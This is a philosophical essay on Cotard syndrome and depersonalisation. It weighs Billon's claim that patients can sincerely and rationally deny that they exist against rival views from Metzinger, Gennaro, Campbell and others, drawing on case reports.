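The best evidence of good reasoning comes from people with depersonalisation, but it is not clear that they doubt they exist. One said of the idea that he had lost his existence, "I never forgot that it was illusory." Dugas and a colleague wrote that another knows he exists "but he does not feel it". Billon counts such people as doubters because if it seems to someone as if he doesn't exist, he can at least conceive that he doesn't. But a person can conceive of something, and even have a vivid impression of it, without being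 uncertain whether it is true.

Cotard patients do deny that they exist, but the evidence that they reason well is weaker. It consists mostly of doctors' impressions and studies of deluded people in general, many of whom had schizophrenia. The evidence of good reasoning is strongest for the people whose doubt about their own existence is least clear.

This weakens Billon's argument but does not defeat it, because even one patient who reasoned well and sincerely denied existing would count against the other two explanations. Janet's patient Lætitia comes close. She saw that her heartbeat conflicted with her claims and tried to reconcile them, yet she would end a conversation by saying "you do not exist and I do not exist, goodbye". Billon claims only that his explanation best fits the present evidence, and accepts that patients may have some subtle fault in reasoning.

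The philosopher Tyler Burge has suggested that fully grasping "I" requires the ability to reason critically about one's own thoughts, as well as logic. Perhaps patients who deny existing have lost that ability. Billon replies that depersonalised people constantly criticise their own impressions, and that a loss of critical reasoning would not explain why their experience is abnormal. His first point again depends on assuming that depersonalised people doubt that they exist.

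### Denying that one exists without contradiction

The philosopher George Graham asks how anyone can make a claim that is incompatible with understanding that they are making it. José Luis Bermúdez calls the beliefs of Cotard patients "pragmatically self-defeating". In 2004 Ratcliffe wrote that if we take the patients literally, they have recklessly abandoned rationality, though he later allowed that the claim to be dead might not be absurd.

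Billon answers that these patients doubt only that they are entitled to call themselves "I". Such a patient can agree that anyone entitled to call themselves "I" must exist. The rule about rational belief doesn't require her to give up this doubt, because it applies only to people who can think of themselves as "I". When Janet asked a patient why he avoided the word, he answered that he was "not Myself at all".

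Many patients do say "I", even when they say "I do not exist". But some compare their own speech to a machine's, and a weighing machine can play the words "I speak your weight" without thinking of itself. Billon also suggests that patients who say "I do not exist" may be rejecting the word "I" rather than making a statement about the person it refers to. Similarly, someone who says "I'm not tired, I'm exhausted" is objecting to the word "tired", since an exhausted person is tired.

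A defender of the second explanation could say the patient must at least admit that her thought has a thinker and that she is that thinker. Billon answers that a rational person can doubt whether a thought has exactly one thinker. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who was not ill, asked how she could know that "I" was not ten thinkers thinking in unison. The depersonalised man who said "we" because his thoughts seemed to come from a public body had much the same idea.

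This answer works better for some patients than for others. It works best when the patient still allows that something exists, such as ten thinkers or a talking machine. When père Lambert said that he was no longer there and that a machine had taken his place, he was wrong but did not contradict himself, because he allowed that something was speaking. Patients who say that nothing exists rule out even a speaker. Billon sees no clear reason why a rational person could not doubt even that there are thoughts. But asserting that there are none is harder to defend than doubting that there are any, so these patients are more plausibly contradicting themselves or speaking loosely.

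### Whether patients mean what they say

The problem would disappear if patients didn't believe what they say. Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist and philosopher, thought delusions like these were beyond understanding. Campbell argued that Cotard patients can't be using words with their usual meanings, since a man may say he is dead while walking and talking, and may realise that nobody will agree. The psychologist Louis Sass replied that "dead" and "alive" have several ordinary meanings. Patients who call themselves "living dead" may be using the words in one of these senses, to say that their lives have lost all feeling.

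Some patients clearly mean more than this, because they say that their hearts or brains have stopped working and give this as evidence that they are dead. But a person can say something in its ordinary sense and still only half believe it, so it helps to look at what patients do.

A patient who says she is dead may sincerely believe it even if she appears to attempt suicide. Mademoiselle X's attempts to burn herself fitted her belief that only fire could end her existence. Billon mentions patients who wound themselves because they want to feel genuine pain again, which an observer could easily mistake for attempted suicide. If a patient who says he is dead clearly intends to die, that counts against a settled belief, unless his belief comes and goes or he thinks he is not yet completely dead. RB, for example, placed himself somewhere between Heaven and Hell.

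Other behaviour suggests that patients mean what they say. Some of Cotard's patients asked to be buried and refused to eat. Gennaro (2020), in *Cotard syndrome, self-awareness, and I-concepts*, cites a man who said he had become an invisible ghost. About two months before he entered hospital, he had concluded that he did not need to eat because he was already dead. JK's guilt about claiming benefits as a dead woman and another patient's letter advising her husband to remarry also fit what they said. By contrast, the man with general paralysis who said he never ate kept eating enormous amounts. Depressed people often stop eating for other reasons, so refusing food is weaker evidence than the letter or the guilt.

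All of this evidence concerns the belief that one is dead. A person who asks for burial presumably thinks that there is something to bury, so the request does not show that she believes she doesn't exist. It is hard to think of any action that would. Refusing to talk, as Lætitia did, comes close, and so does never saying "I", which takes some effort. Conduct is therefore evidence that a fair number of patients sincerely mean "I am dead", but it is much weaker evidence that patients sincerely mean "I do not exist".

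Billon also argues from what patients say after they recover. If they had misunderstood the word "dead", they should later realise that they had been alive all along, but some do not. One of Young and Leafhead's patients still said after recovering that she had been a living dead person. This is a good reply to Campbell but not to Sass, because a patient who had used "dead" to mean that she felt nothing would have no reason to take it back.

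### A brain that represents itself as absent

Even if patients sincerely and consistently deny that they exist, we still need to know how this could seem true to them. On Billon's account, the patient has lost the feature that makes an experience seem to be her own, so it no longer seems to her that she exists. This is different from having the impression that she does not exist. Someone who hasn't looked in a cupboard has no impression that there is a cup in it, while someone who looks and finds it empty has the impression that there is no cup. Depersonalised people and Cotard patients both describe something more like an impression that they do not exist than the mere lack of an impression that they do.

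Billon can say that people are so used to their experiences seeming to be theirs that they notice when this stops. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a more direct explanation: the brain can represent the person as not existing. In *Being No One*, he argues that nobody has ever been or had a self. In *Précis*, a summary of the book, Metzinger (2005) explains that the brain builds a model of the world and, within it, a model of the whole organism. We cannot recognise this self-model as a model, so we take what it represents for a self that is simply there. Gerrans's account of Cotard syndrome uses a similar idea, but Metzinger draws the more radical conclusion that the organism and the model exist, while the self is only how things appear to the organism.

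On this theory, a brain could in principle have experience without any self-model. Metzinger calls the simplest form of consciousness "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness". A creature with only this would experience a single unified world, frozen in the present, with no point of view on it. Cotard patients, however, must have some kind of self-model, since they remember their past, argue with their doctors and say a great deal about themselves, though its content would be unusual.

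*From Descartes to Cotard* (k-punk, 2008), a blog post, quotes an essay in which Metzinger applies the idea to the syndrome. He argues that a fully conscious person can truthfully describe his experience of himself as "non-existence", in the sense that he sincerely reports how things seem to him. Metzinger considers the report logically incoherent, but says any good theory of the mind has to explain how a brain can produce it. He adds that, apart from these patients, only people describing certain mystical experiences sometimes consistently avoid "I".

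The blog post goes further and misleadingly concludes that, for Metzinger, "I don't exist" is true. Metzinger does say that there are no selves, but on his theory this is as true of healthy people as of patients. A patient who says that she doesn't exist is making a claim about herself in particular. She thinks that other people exist and she does not, or that she used to exist and has stopped.

Metzinger's explanation accounts for the difference between finding no sign of oneself and finding oneself absent. But it is hard to say what it would involve for a model to have "non-existence" as its content. A map can leave out a village, or it can mark the place where a village used to be. If the patient's self-model only leaves things out, Metzinger's explanation is close to Billon's. If it marks the person as gone, we would want to know how a brain does that, and how it differs from simply believing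 that one is gone.

### Awareness of oneself in every experience

Many philosophers hold that a person can't have any experience without being aware of herself as the one having it. Someone who is conscious but finds no self in her experience looks like a counterexample.

Higher-order theories of consciousness seem especially vulnerable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that, on these theories, a mental state is conscious when another mental state is directed at it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the second state is a thought. A woman's desire for a glass of water is conscious when she also thinks, in effect, "I am in this state", without having worked this out from her own behaviour. Every conscious state therefore depends on a thought that contains "I", but a patient who thinks that she doesn't exist seems unable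 to have such a thought.

Gennaro, who defends this kind of theory, replies that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only when a person introspects, or attends to her own mind. He suggests that a Cotard patient has two conscious states: a feeling that she, her body or her thoughts are unfamiliar, and a belief that she is dead or does not exist. Each is conscious because a separate unconscious thought of the form "I am in this state" accompanies it. The patient's two states may conflict, but that is not a problem for the theory.

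He also thinks that whatever a patient says still refers to the patient in some way. Someone who says "I am dead" has still said "I". The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy makes a similar point in an excerpt from his popular book on BookBrowse, where he writes that there is still an "I" claiming not to exist. This shows that the claim is false, but it is poor evidence of how the patient thinks of herself. Most sentences need a grammatical subject, and the patients who call themselves "it" or "this" manage without "I". Gennaro accepts that the wording may mislead.

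The conflict may sometimes be milder than it looks. Gennaro points out that "I" can refer to a person's body or mind. The man who thought he was a ghost believed that his body was dead and that he was still around, which is no more contradictory than believing in life after death. Graham, who believed that his brain was dead but his mind was alive, drew the same distinction. However, this distinction does not resolve the conflict for patients who say that no part of them exists.

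Gennaro shows that Cotard syndrome is compatible with higher-order theories, but not that it supports them. The thoughts he relies on are unconscious, so a patient could not report their absence, and nothing she says could be evidence that she lacks them. A critic might reasonably find this too easy a way to deal with the counterexample.

Gennaro's view of mineness is easier to test. He denies that ordinary experience includes any feeling that it is one's own. He thinks that when we watch a concert, we are usually aware of the concert and not of ourselves, and that the feeling appears only when we introspect. If so, patients should notice that something is missing mainly when they examine their own minds, and much less when they are absorbed in something else. Billon should expect the loss to affect all their experience, whether or not they are attending to it. Doctors could signal patients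 at random moments and ask what they were doing and how it seemed, although the question itself would make them introspect.

Gennaro also questions an inference that Billon's account needs, because losing something may make experience strange even if we never experienced that thing before. When the inner ear fails, the room seems to spin, but healthy people don't feel the signals from their inner ears. Some process that we are never aware of might similarly keep our experience normal, and its failure might produce a feeling that one's experiences are not one's own. The patients' complaints would then be accurate about how things seem to them now, but would be little evidence of what healthy people feel. Patients describe the change as a loss, but, as with derealisation, that is only limited evidence against this possibility.

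The philosopher Marie Guillot offers a compromise, which Gennaro finds partly plausible. She distinguishes between being aware of an experience, being aware of oneself in having it, and being aware of it as one's own. She thinks typical Cotard patients still have the first kind of awareness but have lost the other two. If she is right, these patients are counterexamples to the claim that all experience includes awareness of oneself, but not to the weaker claim that people are always aware of their experiences.

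### Missing experience, mistaken reports and a missing feature

Some patients seem to report that they have no experience at all. One of Janet's patients said, "I see without seeing, I am a blind man who sees." Another said that he was conscious of being unconscious. But patients who say they see nothing can describe what is in front of them, and those who say they feel nothing pull their hands away from a pinprick. Billon takes the reports seriously and suggests that what it is like to see or feel has faded, while the ability to use the information remains. Such a patient could still tell a pain from an itch by what it made him do.

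Experience may well fade to some degree, since depersonalised people say that colours look weaker and that things seem to lie behind a curtain or a fine mesh. But there is no good evidence that it disappears altogether. Patients find their condition strange and often horrible. The man who told Janet that he was "not Myself at all" said that it was "awful to elude oneself", which he could not have felt if he experienced nothing. RB's terror at the ward clock is also hard to reconcile with an absence of experience. Billon leaves open whether the fading is ever complete.

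The patients may instead be wrong about their own experience. They are certainly wrong about whether they exist, and a delusion might also distort how they describe what they feel. Metzinger points out that people with brain injuries are often unaware of what they have lost, which he takes to show that people can be wrong about the contents of their own minds. This seems right, but it also makes a Cotard patient's description of his experience riskier to trust. Patient R insists that he can smell, although he has no working sense of smell. A man who says that his experience contains no trace of himself could be making the opposite mistake, denying something that is there.

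The reports are unlikely to all be mistaken in this way. Depersonalised people have no delusion to defend, yet many independently complain that a "feeling of 'I'" or an "awareness of myself" has gone. They also try to correct for this, which would be odd if their experience had not changed. The evidence therefore favours the view that something in their experiences is missing or altered, and that this affects whether the experiences seem to be theirs. The same is probably true of many Cotard patients, though for those who have never been depersonalised without a delusion, we have only reports made while they were deluded.

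This does not show that anyone has been conscious with no awareness of themselves at all. People with milder depersonalisation say only that their feeling of "I" is unclear. Billon suggests that in severe cases the feeling may become so weak that patients no longer recognise it and report that it has gone. Philosophers who think that every experience includes some awareness of its subject can accept this, as long as they allow that the awareness can be very faint. But they would have to give up the stronger claim that this awareness is always enough to make people certain that they exist.
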